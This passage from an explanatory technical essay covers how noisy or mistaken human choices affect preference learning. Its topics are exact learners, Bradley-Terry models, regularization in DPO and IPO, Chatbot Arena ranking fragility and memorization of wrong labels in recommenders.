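choices are enough if ε is below one half. The true rule contradicts a share ε of the recorded choices, because those are the flipped ones. A rule that is wrong on a share γ of choices contradicts the correctly recorded ones among them but agrees with the flipped ones, so its overall rate of contradictions is ε + γ(1 − 2ε). The learner has to detect the gap of γ(1 − 2ε) between the two rates. Telling two proportions apart takes a number of observations that grows with one over the square of the gap, which accounts for both squared terms. Replacing ε with an upper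 bound keeps the guarantee valid, so the learner doesn't need the exact flip rate.

In the film example, with ε = 0.1, this formula gives about 1,760 choices. A sharper analysis by Laird reduces this to about 180. It counts only the choices on which a wrong rule and the true rule disagree, because the others don't help the learner distinguish the two. This replaces γ² with γ but leaves the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)². In 1996, Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur proved a lower bound containing the same factor, so no learner can avoid it in general.

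The comparison between 50 and 180 makes exact learning look more efficient than it is. The figure of 50 holds only if every choice is right, and at ε = 0.1 the probability that 50 choices contain no error is about 0.5%. An exact learner given ordinary human choices would almost always eliminate the true limit long before the 50th choice.

### Rules that noise makes hard to find

For some rules, finding the one that best fits noisy data takes too much computation, even when there is enough data. The standard example is a parity rule, which gives the answer yes when an odd number of the yes-or-no features in a hidden set are present. A viewer who likes only old films without subtitles and new films with subtitles follows a parity rule on two features, "old" and "subtitled".

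Suppose there are 100 features, any of which may be in the hidden set, and the examples are random. If the answers contain no errors, each example gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and the unknowns represent which features are in the set. Slightly more than 100 examples normally determine the solution. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to cancel unknowns, finds it in around a million elementary steps.

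Adding equations together also adds up their errors. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, the sum of two answers is wrong 18 per cent of the time, and the sum of ten is wrong 45 per cent of the time. Elimination typically combines about half the equations to isolate a single unknown, so the result is wrong almost half the time.

Laird's bound implies that about 530 noisy examples are still enough for the true set to contradict the fewest examples, with 95 per cent probability. But finding it by comparing all 2^100 possible sets, or about 10^30, is infeasible. The best general methods, which started with an algorithm by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman in the early 2000s, are faster, but their running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of features. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, though some cryptographic systems depend on there being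 none.

Parity is an extreme case, and few tastes resemble it. Finding the best running-time limit in noisy data only requires counting contradictions seven times. Michael Kearns identified a broad class of learning methods that tolerate random flips. They use the data only through averages, such as the share of watched films that run under two hours, and a few errors barely change an average. These methods fail on parity because no small group of features gives any information about the answer. Noise therefore adds the most computational difficulty when a rule depends on precise combinations of many features.

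### Language models trained by an exact learner

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model learns to infer preferences better from correct answers or from the guesses of a Bayesian learner. In each of five rounds, a simulated user picks one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and picks the flight with the highest weighted total. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0 leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. An assistant recommends a flight in each round and then learns which one the user chose. The researchers measured the assistant's accuracy on 100 new sets of flights.

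The benchmark was a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts with equal probabilities for all 624 candidate users. It multiplies a candidate's probability by 1 if that candidate would have made the observed choice and by 0 otherwise, so it is an exact learner. It improves on plain elimination by averaging the preference weights of all the remaining candidates, instead of committing to one, and recommending the flight that scores highest under that average. It was right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

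Three small language models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reached only 37 or 38 per cent after five rounds and barely improved after the first. More recent models seem to learn from longer records. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini and Claude up to 125 choices by simulated investors who divided a budget between two risky assets. The recommendations generally improved with more choices, but GPT-5 learned an investor's aversion to risk better than a specific aversion to disappointing outcomes. These investors also chose without error, so the experiment doesn't show how the models handle mistakes.

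Qiu and colleagues then trained each of the three small models in two ways on 6,240 conversations. In "oracle teaching", the assistant in the conversation always recommended the flight the user wanted. In "Bayesian teaching", it recommended whatever the Bayesian Assistant would have guessed, which was often wrong in the early rounds.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
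|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant's guesses were better training material than the correct answers, even though some of the guesses were wrong. The correct answer in the first round depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, so a model cannot infer it from the conversation, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guess always follows from the choices so far. Random mistakes did not have the same benefit. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on correct answers but replaced 40 per cent of them with random wrong flights, which is about the Bayesian Assistant's error rate, accuracy reached only 45 per cent.

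Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) followed up this work in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*. They found that the Gemma model trained on guesses matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on correct answers. They also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations and fed those beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's decision formula. This raised agreement by 2 percentage points for the model trained on guesses and by 9 for the model trained on correct answers. The latter had apparently picked up information about the user that it did not use in its recommendations.

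The users in the training conversations and the main tests were perfectly consistent, and exact learning works best with such users. To test it with inconsistent users, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced one or three of a user's choices with random ones. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy fell from 81 to 68 per cent with one random choice and to 42 per cent with three. A random pick among three flights is right a third of the time, so these averages include users who made fewer errors than they had random choices. If accuracy stayed at 81 per cent when the single random pick was right, it must have fallen to about 62 per cent when the pick was wrong.

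Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test in which simulated users picked a flight other than their favourite with a set probability. When that probability was between 10 and 60 per cent, the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant. The model had only approximately copied the Bayesian Assistant's exact rule, and the approximate version was more tolerant of users' errors.

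The same thing happened with real people. The researchers asked 500 participants to rate their preferences for the four features and then choose flights in five rounds. They told participants to stick to their ratings and made them think for at least 30 seconds before each choice, but the choices still matched the stated preferences only 60 per cent of the time. The trained models and the Bayesian Assistant were less accurate than with simulated users, but the models trained on guesses consistently beat those trained on correct answers and also beat the Bayesian Assistant. The untrained models did better than with simulated users, probably because most people want cheap flights, but did not improve from round to round.

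The 40 per cent mismatch is not a flip rate, because five-point ratings record preferences only crudely and a person may weigh price against duration in ways that a sum of four terms cannot express. But whether a mismatch comes from a slip or from an oversimplified list of candidates, it can make an exact learner eliminate the best available description of the user.

Qiu and colleagues take the result as evidence that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic programs. The comparison supports this only for symbolic programs that, like theirs, allow for no noise. With ε = 0.1, their program could have given a probability of 0.9 to the flight with the highest total and 0.05 to each of the other two. A wrong choice would then have reduced the probability of the true weights by a factor of 18 relative to a candidate that fitted the choice, and later choices could have reversed the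 drop. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to recommend films using a teacher that does allow for noise. The teacher applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each comparison between two films, so a surprising answer makes a set of weights less probable without ruling it out.

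## How far do a few wrong choices move a fitted preference model?

A Bradley-Terry model survives a wrong choice that would leave an exact learner with no rule at all, but the choice can still move its scores a long way. Suppose the film site offers the viewer the same two films, A and B, on ten occasions. If the viewer picks A k times out of n, the logistic loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals k/n. Writing d for A's score minus B's score, this means σ(d) = k/n, so

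d = ln(k / (n − k))

When all ten choices favor A, there is no finite best-fitting gap, because a wider gap always lowers the loss a little further. The total loss on the ten choices is 0.07 at a gap of 5 and 0.0005 at a gap of 10. One wrong choice brings the best-fitting gap down from infinity to ln 9, about 2.2. A second lowers it by only 0.8, to ln 4, about 1.4.

An infinite gap still ranks the films correctly if the viewer never errs. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that a model with random choice can fit perfectly consistent choices by scaling up its scores. But the size of the gap then depends on when training stops, so the site can't use it to measure how strongly the viewer prefers A.

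### Why clean data need regularization too

The infinite gap does more damage when it rests on very little data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. All the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with no added slips. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between the first two options, but the fitted gap between the first and third is infinite whichever one wins their single comparison. The third wins with probability 0.27. The model then ranks it infinitely far above the best option, and a program trained to maximize the learned score would always choose it.

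With a fixed mix of comparisons, the fitted scores approach the true ones as the number of choices grows, so more data would solve the problem in principle. But a large dataset can contain many options that appear only once or twice. Zhu and colleagues prove that an example like theirs exists for every dataset size above 500.

Regularization, a penalty on large scores, keeps the gaps finite. If the penalty is d²/2, ten choices out of ten give a gap of 1.6, nine out of ten give 1.2, and a single choice gives 0.4. With 1,000 comparisons, the same penalty has little effect. If the only comparison goes the wrong way, the worse answer still scores higher, but only by 0.4. With β = 1, training a language model on that gap multiplies the odds of the worse answer by about 1.5, whereas an infinite gap would make the model give that answer every time.

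In DPO, β sets how strongly training discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point, but it only rescales the margin. The loss on an undisputed comparison therefore keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that for near-certain preferences the implied reward gap tends to infinity whatever the value of β. Identity preference optimization, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target of ½. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), this avoided overfitting in a small synthetic experiment where DPO was prone to it.

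### The pull of a single choice

The effect of one choice on the fit depends on the slope of the loss. For a recorded choice with margin m, the chosen option's score minus the rejected option's, the loss is −ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)). Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m), so training raises the margin with strength σ(−m). When the model scores A above B by d, a choice of A has margin d and raises the gap with strength σ(−d). A choice of B has margin −d and lowers the gap with strength σ(d), which is e^d times as strong.

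| Score gap | Pull of an agreeing choice | Pull of a contradicting choice | Right choices offset by one wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 55 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.998 | 403 |

At a gap of 4, the formula predicts that the viewer chooses A about 55 times for every choice of B, so one wrong click offsets about 55 right ones. If wrong clicks are more frequent than that, the gap shrinks until the right and wrong clicks offset each other.

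A contradicting choice moves the gap less when the data already contain many like it. With R choices for A and W for B, one more choice of B lowers the gap by ln((W + 1)/W), or roughly 1/W, and one more choice of A raises it by roughly 1/R. If the viewer has chosen A 982 times and B 18 times, the gap is 4.0. Another choice of B lowers it by 0.054, while another choice of A raises it by 0.001. For a pair split 500 to 500, either choice moves the gap by only 0.002. So the fitted strength of a clear preference depends mainly on the few choices that contradict it, which are also the ones most likely to be mistakes.

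Under the logistic loss, the pull of a choice never exceeds 1, however badly it contradicts the model. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) contrasts this with the exponential loss in AdaBoost, a method that combines many crude rules into one score. The exponential loss penalizes an example with margin m by e^(−m), so at a margin of −4 the example pulls with strength 55, compared with 0.98 under the logistic loss. With some other losses, the pull weakens again once the contradiction becomes extreme.

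### What uniform flips do to preference strengths

A pull of 0.98 from a wrong choice sounds alarming, but errors spread evenly over the data partly cancel. Let p be the probability that the viewer chooses A before any flips occur. The site records A if the viewer chose A and no flip occurred, or if the viewer chose B and a flip reversed the record. With a flip rate of ε, the probability of recording A is

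p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p + ε(1 − 2p)

With unlimited data, a model that can represent any set of probabilities will learn these new ones. At ε = 0.1, the changes are as follows:

| p before flips | p after flips | Gap before | Gap after | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 46% |
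| 0.999 | 0.8998 | 6.91 | 2.20 | 32% |

Subtracting ½ from both sides of the formula shows that the flips shrink the probability's distance from ½ to 1 − 2ε times its original size. This factor is positive as long as ε is below one half, so an option that people chose more often than not before the flips is still ahead afterwards, and a stronger preference still looks stronger than a weaker one.

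The flips compress the strengths unevenly, though. At ε = 0.1, weak preferences keep about 80 per cent of their gap. However strong a preference is, its fitted gap cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 at ε = 0.1 and 1.4 at ε = 0.2. A choice that the viewer would make 999 times in 1,000 therefore looks almost the same as one the viewer would make 99 times in 100.

*ROPO* proves that the best possible DPO model ends up with exactly these altered probabilities, and concludes that DPO is not noise-tolerant. That conclusion is fair for the strength of the preferences, but the same theorem implies that the model still favours the right answer in every pair. The loss of strength doesn't affect a site that only shows the highest-scoring film, but it is serious for a language model if the worse answer is dangerous. With β = 1, a model trained on a true gap of 4.6 would multiply the odds of the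 better answer by 99, whereas with the compressed gap it would multiply them by about 8.

### When the order is not safe

The argument assumes that the model can fit each pair's probability separately. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models give each option a single score, so the scores fitted to some comparisons determine the predictions for others. Because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, the model can then reverse the order of two options. Suppose films A, B, C and D have true scores of 6, 5, 3 and 0, and the data contain unlimited comparisons of A with D, C with D and B with C, but none of A with B. With ε = 0.1, the gap of 6 between A and D shrinks to 2.18, the gap of 3 between C and D to 1.83, and the gap of 2 between B and C to 1.42. The single large gap loses more than the two smaller ones combined, so the model places A 2.18 above D but B 3.25 above D. It predicts that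 the viewer will choose B over A 75 per cent of the time, although under the true scores the viewer would choose A 73 per cent of the time.

Models that compute scores from a few features face a more general version of the problem. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) discusses a 2010 result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio about linear scorers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The result covers the logistic loss and a broad family of similar losses. For any flip rate above zero, Long and Servedio construct data that a linear scorer could classify perfectly, yet training on the flipped labels produces one that does no better than guessing. A flipped label on a clear case pulls on the weights at almost full strength, so training reduces the margins on clear cases. Because the same weights also score close cases, this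 change can push those cases to the wrong side.

This is a worst case with artificial data. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the model can represent any function, although such a model needs more data. They also prove that strong regularization makes most standard learners tolerant of uniform flips. The table of pulls suggests that this is because every choice pulls with a strength of about one half when all the gaps are close to zero. A wrong choice then counts no more than a right one, so the model follows the majority of choices.

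With few comparisons, flipped choices can reverse the fitted order of two options, even in a sufficiently flexible model. If the viewer prefers A with probability 0.60, the majority of 25 choices favours B about 15 per cent of the time. If each choice is then flipped with probability ε = 0.1, the probability of recording A falls to 0.58, and the risk of a majority for B rises to about 21 per cent. With 1,000 choices, the risk is negligible in both cases.

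The flip rate must also be unrelated to the features of the pair. If striking posters raised it above one half for some pairs, the model would learn the reverse of the true preference for those pairs, no matter how much data it had.

### Preferences near certainty

Indirect comparisons are especially delicate when they pass through a near-certain preference. In a Bradley-Terry model the gap between A and B equals the gap between A and C plus the gap between C and B, so the odds multiply:

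odds(A over B) = odds(A over C) × odds(C over B)

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) works through a case in which people choose A over C with probability 0.99 and C over B with probability 0.02. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 49, so the model should predict that people choose A over B with odds of about 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. Two training runs on the same data might learn slightly different values for A over C. If one run learns 0.9999, its predicted probability of A over B is 0.995. If the other learns 0.9801, its prediction is 0.50. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first run, but its formula gives 0.995.) The runs differ by only two percentage points on A over C, which both fit well, but by about 50 points on A over B, which neither has seen.

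Differentiating the formula gives the sensitivity directly. Writing p for the probability of A over C and q for the probability of C over B, the prediction for A over B changes at the rate

q(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq − 1)²

for each unit of change in p. At p = 0.99 and q = 0.02, the rate is about 22.

The example is less unusual than it looks, because a 0.02 probability of C over B means that B beats C 98 per cent of the time. A and B both almost always beat C, and the model ranks them by how rarely each loses to C. Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons of A with C, and B still beats C 98 per cent of the time. The predicted probability that A beats B then depends on how many times A loses to C.

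| A's losses to C in 100 comparisons | Predicted probability of A over B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 |

Three stray clicks are enough to reverse the order of A and B, even though none of them involved B.

To look for this effect in a language model, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, 99 per cent of the comparisons between the first animal and the second favoured the first. The share favouring the second over the third varied from 0 to 100 per cent in 5-point steps, and no comparison paired the first with the third. They asked each trained model for its preference 200 times. The learned preferences jumped from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the training data, but some jumps occurred where the formula does not predict high sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively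 attribute these to existing biases in the model and training difficulties.

Xu and Kankanhalli describe a trade-off for developers between accepting this sensitivity and deliberately weakening dominant preferences. Uniform flips weaken those preferences unintentionally. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02 become 0.892 and 0.116, and the prediction for A over B falls from 0.67 to 0.52. The model becomes less sensitive to single clicks but loses most of the evidence that A is better. Asking people to rank three or more options at once also reduces the sensitivity, but each answer costs more to collect.

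### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena also ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to human choices. Anyone can enter a question on the site, read the answers of two models and vote for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first.

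Trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores, using the slope of the fitted scores with respect to that vote's weight. They delete the votes that contribute most to the leader's advantage, then refit the preference model exactly to confirm that the order changes. The search can miss smaller sets, so the true minimum may be lower than the numbers below. The study also covers other public ranking sites, results from two sports, and MT-Bench, the set of 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues used to compare chatbots.

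| Data | Deletions that change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web programming) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
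| MT-Bench, AI judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Professional tennis matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five, and deleting one changed the top ten. Small samples don't explain the swap, because both GPT-4 versions had been compared many times.

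Both deleted votes recorded a GPT-4 preview losing to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b in one case and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. Deleting such votes should move a strong model's score most, because a win over a weak model barely affects the score, while a loss to one has nearly the largest effect a single vote can have.

Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking that counts models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. Deleting 29 votes still changed the group of models in first place. Random deletions had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 per cent of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials.

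### Close scores or wrong votes?

The number of votes that can change a ranking does not show how many votes are wrong. If 1,000 people compare two models and 501 prefer the first, deleting three of their votes puts the second model ahead, even if all 1,000 people voted exactly as they meant to. Similarly, official basketball records rarely name the wrong winner, yet 17 of the 109,892 games in the data are enough to change which team comes first. Huang and colleagues suggest the reason is that the best teams are close in skill.

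Close scores also explain much of the fragility of Chatbot Arena's ranking. When Huang and colleagues removed all comparisons involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required deleting 38 votes instead of two. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it required deleting 63. That is still only about 0.1 per cent of the votes, so a wider gap makes the ranking more stable but not secure. Huang and colleagues attribute the greater stability of MT-Bench to its expert judges and carefully written questions. But MT-Bench compares only six models, and the study does not separate the effect of vote quality from that of the gap between the leaders.

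It is harder to tell whether the two deleted votes were mistakes. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which preferred the GPT-4 answer each time and rated the difference as easy to see. But one user had asked how to package Python code and the other had asked for C++ projects for a student's CV, and either may have had a reason to like the weaker model's answer. Some upsets are also normal, since the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that with a gap of 3 between two models, the weaker one will win about 5 per cent of the time. Deleting one model's upsets while keeping its rival's therefore biases the comparison, even if some of the deleted votes were careless.

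To measure the effect of bad votes, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) replaced 10 per cent of Chatbot Arena votes with random ones, in a case study that Huang and colleagues describe. Two models moved by up to five places. About half of the random votes match the originals by chance, so this flipped about 5 per cent of the votes. With many direct comparisons between models, uniform flips at that rate would shrink the gaps between scores without changing the order. The two models therefore probably moved because their scores were close to their neighbours' or depended on indirect comparisons.

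A clear preference in direct comparisons is much harder to overturn. If 600 of 1,000 people prefer A, flipping each choice with probability ε = 0.1 lowers A's expected count to 580. B would come out ahead only if at least 101 of the people who prefer A were recorded as choosing B.

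## When does a flexible model memorize the wrong choices?

When 1,000 people judge the same pair of answers, the right choices can outnumber the wrong ones. Datasets for training language models typically contain each pair only once, with a single label, so there are rarely other labels to outweigh a wrong one. A flexible enough model can then fit a wrong label as closely as a right one. A model memorizes when it fits individual training choices in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones.

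### Why a large network can fit every label

A model with one adjustable number for each recorded choice can usually fit any set of labels, just as 100 equations with 100 unknowns usually have a solution. Large networks often have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, and *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that ordinary training finds such a fit. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. The networks still learned to reproduce the labels perfectly with the same training settings. They also fitted the training set perfectly when only some of the labels were random, regardless of the proportion.

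A network can fit purely random labels, but it then does no better than chance on new images because there is nothing to learn. The same kind of network fits the original labels just as well and also predicts new images accurately. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from this contrast that being limited to simple rules is not what makes networks generalize. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the ability to fit random labels doesn't mean a network will fail on real ones. A model that fits its training choices perfectly may therefore have learned the preference rule or nothing at all.

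Some preference models cannot memorize every choice. A Bradley-Terry model that gives each film one score cannot fit both a choice of A over B and a choice of B over A. This rarely limits a reward model that scores chatbot answers from their text, because most answers appear in only one comparison.

The harm from memorization depends on how the model uses individual records. A learner might handle each new choice by copying the most similar recorded one. If similar choices follow the same preference and the flip rate ε is 0.1, this learner is wrong on 10 per cent of new choices. Taking the majority of the five most similar records would cut the error rate to 0.9 per cent.

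### Why shared patterns come first

Suppose a viewer on a film site chooses between a short film and a long one 100 times, with different films each time. The viewer picks the short film 90 times, and the other ten choices are stray clicks. The site's model has one weight for being the shorter film, which affects all 100 pairs, and a separate weight for each pair's peculiarities, such as the titles.

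All the weights start at zero, so each record pulls with a strength of 0.5. The 90 right choices pull the shared weight up and the ten wrong ones pull it down, for a net pull of 40. Each separate weight gets only the pull of 0.5 from its own record, so the shared weight initially grows 80 times as fast as any separate weight.

The shared weight slows down as it approaches ln 9, or about 2.2, where the total pulls from the right and wrong choices balance. By then each right choice pulls with a strength of only about 0.1 and each wrong one with about 0.9, so the separate weights of the wrong pairs keep growing. If each training step changes a weight by a hundredth of the pull on it, the shared weight reaches 2.0 after about 20 steps, but the model takes about 360 steps to fit the ten wrong choices.

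Real networks are harder to analyse. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes a mathematical result that deep linear models, which stack several layers but can only represent linear functions, learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and the noisy ones late. For real networks, the evidence is mainly experimental. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real and noisy versions of two image collections and found that networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorized.

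In the film example, memorization doesn't harm predictions about new pairs. A new pair has no separate weight yet, so the prediction depends on the shared weight, which still favours the shorter film. Memorization causes errors when fitting a wrong choice changes numbers that the model also uses for new predictions. This is hard to avoid in a recommender that describes each user with a list of numbers, because a stray click changes that list, which affects the score of every film.

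### News clicks that lasted under ten seconds

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, looked for early learning and memorization in recommenders. Their main dataset, Adressa, contains 419,491 clicks on 6,596 articles by readers of the Norwegian newspaper Adressavisen. They counted a click as a false positive if the reader spent less than ten seconds on the article, and 247,628 clicks (59 per cent) met this definition. In a second dataset, of Amazon book purchases, they counted a purchase as a false positive if the buyer rated the book below 3 out of 5, as buyers did for 7 per cent of about 2.7 million purchases.

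They trained NeuMF, a recommender that combines numerical descriptions of users and items in a neural network, once on all the records and once without the false positives. The test data contained no false positives in either case. Recall@20 is the share of a user's test items that appear in the model's top 20 recommendations. NDCG@20 also gives more credit for items near the top of the list.

| Dataset and measure | Trained without false positives | Trained on everything | Relative drop |
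|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa, Recall@20 | 0.4040 | 0.3081 | 24% |
| Adressa, NDCG@20 | 0.1963 | 0.1732 | 12% |
| Amazon-book, Recall@20 | 0.0293 | 0.0265 | 10% |
| Amazon-book, NDCG@20 | 0.0159 | 0.0145 | 9% |

Wang and colleagues trained NeuMF on all the Adressa clicks and tracked the loss on false positives separately. This loss was clearly higher than the loss on other clicks during the first 1,000 training steps, but the two were almost equal by the end. A simpler recommender trained on the Amazon purchases behaved the same way. Wang and colleagues suggest that the false positives resemble items the user never clicked on, which training treats as examples of what the user doesn't want. The model therefore predicts at first that the user won't click and fits the exceptions later.

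This explanation may also reconcile Wang and colleagues' assumption that false positives are a minority with the Adressa data, where they make up most of the clicks. The training procedure adds one unclicked article for every click, which brings false positives down to about 30 per cent of all training examples.

The loss curves are good evidence of memorization. The drop in recall is weaker evidence that memorization does harm, because a model trained on the full data would learn which headlines attract clicks even if it memorized nothing, while the test measures which articles people go on to read. The model trained on the cleaned clicks has an advantage because the same ten-second limit defines both its training data and the test data. The limit is also crude, since a reader may get what they wanted from a short item in a few seconds.

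### Dropping the clicks that fit worst

Wang and colleagues tried to use the early difference in loss to keep the model from learning the false positives. Their "truncated loss" ignores the clicks with the highest loss at each step. It drops none at the start, when the losses carry little information, then steadily increases the share of clicks it drops, up to a limit. Their "reweighted loss" keeps every click but multiplies each click's loss by a power of its predicted probability. With an exponent of 0.2, a click with a predicted probability of 90 per cent keeps 98 per cent of its weight, while a click with a predicted probability of 1 per cent keeps 40 per cent.

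On Adressa, these methods recovered little of the performance lost to false positives. Wang and colleagues' follow-up, *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021), reported a better result for ordinary training than their earlier paper had, and this removed most of the methods' apparent gain.

| NeuMF on Adressa, Recall@20 | 2020 paper | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| All clicks, ordinary training | 0.3081 | 0.3159 |
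| High-loss clicks dropped | 0.3158 | 0.3106 |
| High-loss clicks down-weighted | 0.3172 | 0.3185 |
| False positives removed beforehand | 0.4040 | 0.4040 |

In the 2021 results, down-weighting closed only 3 per cent of the gap to clean training, and dropping clicks worked slightly worse than doing nothing. The methods did better on the Amazon purchases, where false positives are much rarer. Dropping high-loss purchases raised NeuMF's Recall@100 from 0.0829 to 0.1158.

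It is unclear how much of the improvement on Amazon came from removing mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that the truncated loss removed nearly half the false positives from the training of the simpler recommender. But only about 10 per cent of the dropped purchases were false positives, so for every poorly rated book the method also discarded about nine that the buyer had rated 3 or higher. They report that this was about twice as precise as dropping purchases at random, so a high loss is some evidence of a mistake. But recommendations may also have improved because training concentrated on purchases that are easy to predict.

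A high loss can also indicate a rare but real taste. Suppose a viewer watches forty thrillers and two filmed operas, and other viewers of those thrillers never watch opera. The model will give the operas a low probability, so the truncated loss is likely to drop them before the model can learn from them. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some hard examples are more informative than easy ones, and they describe choosing how many to drop as a trade-off. Performance fell markedly when the limit on the share dropped exceeded 40 per cent. They also found that dropping clicks helped both active users and those with few records, but that doesn't show whether it preserved unusual tastes.

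A few reliable ratings can make the losses more informative. When Wang and colleagues first trained the simpler recommender on purchases known to be good and then applied the truncated loss, its Recall@100 on Amazon rose from 0.1113 to 0.1159. The same initial training without the truncated loss barely improved on ordinary training.

### Pairs labelled once, and a finite target

DPO has a particular problem with pairs that have only one label. The gradient of the logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so if the model can adjust such a pair's margin freely, the margin keeps rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each step is as large as the gradient, the margin would reach 4.6 after 100 steps and 6.9 after 1,000. With β = 0.1, a margin of 4.6 means training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about 10^20. If the label is wrong, training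 favors the worse answer by the same factor.

A model trained with DPO can drift from its starting point even though the DPO loss is derived from an objective that penalizes this drift. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the drift partly to the lack of a reward model, which is an important source of regularization in the two-stage method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the penalty also weakens when preferences are nearly certain. A single label always makes a preference look certain, even when the person was close to indifferent.

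In response, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) developed identity preference optimization (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Its squared loss penalizes margins both below and above the target of ½.

| Margin m | DPO pull, σ(−m) | IPO pull, 1 − 2m |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −3 |

The margin is β times the change in the log-odds, so a margin of ½ corresponds to a change of 1/(2β), which is how *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) writes the target. With β = 0.1, the change is 5, so training stops once it has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer by about 148.

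IPO also responds more evenly to flipped labels. With unlimited data, it scores each answer by its average probability of beating an answer from the comparison pool, so flipping labels at a uniform rate ε multiplies every difference between two answers' scores by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.1, the gap shrinks to 80 per cent of its original size whether the preference is weak or strong. Under the logistic loss, the gap for a 99 per cent preference shrinks to 46 per cent of its original size.

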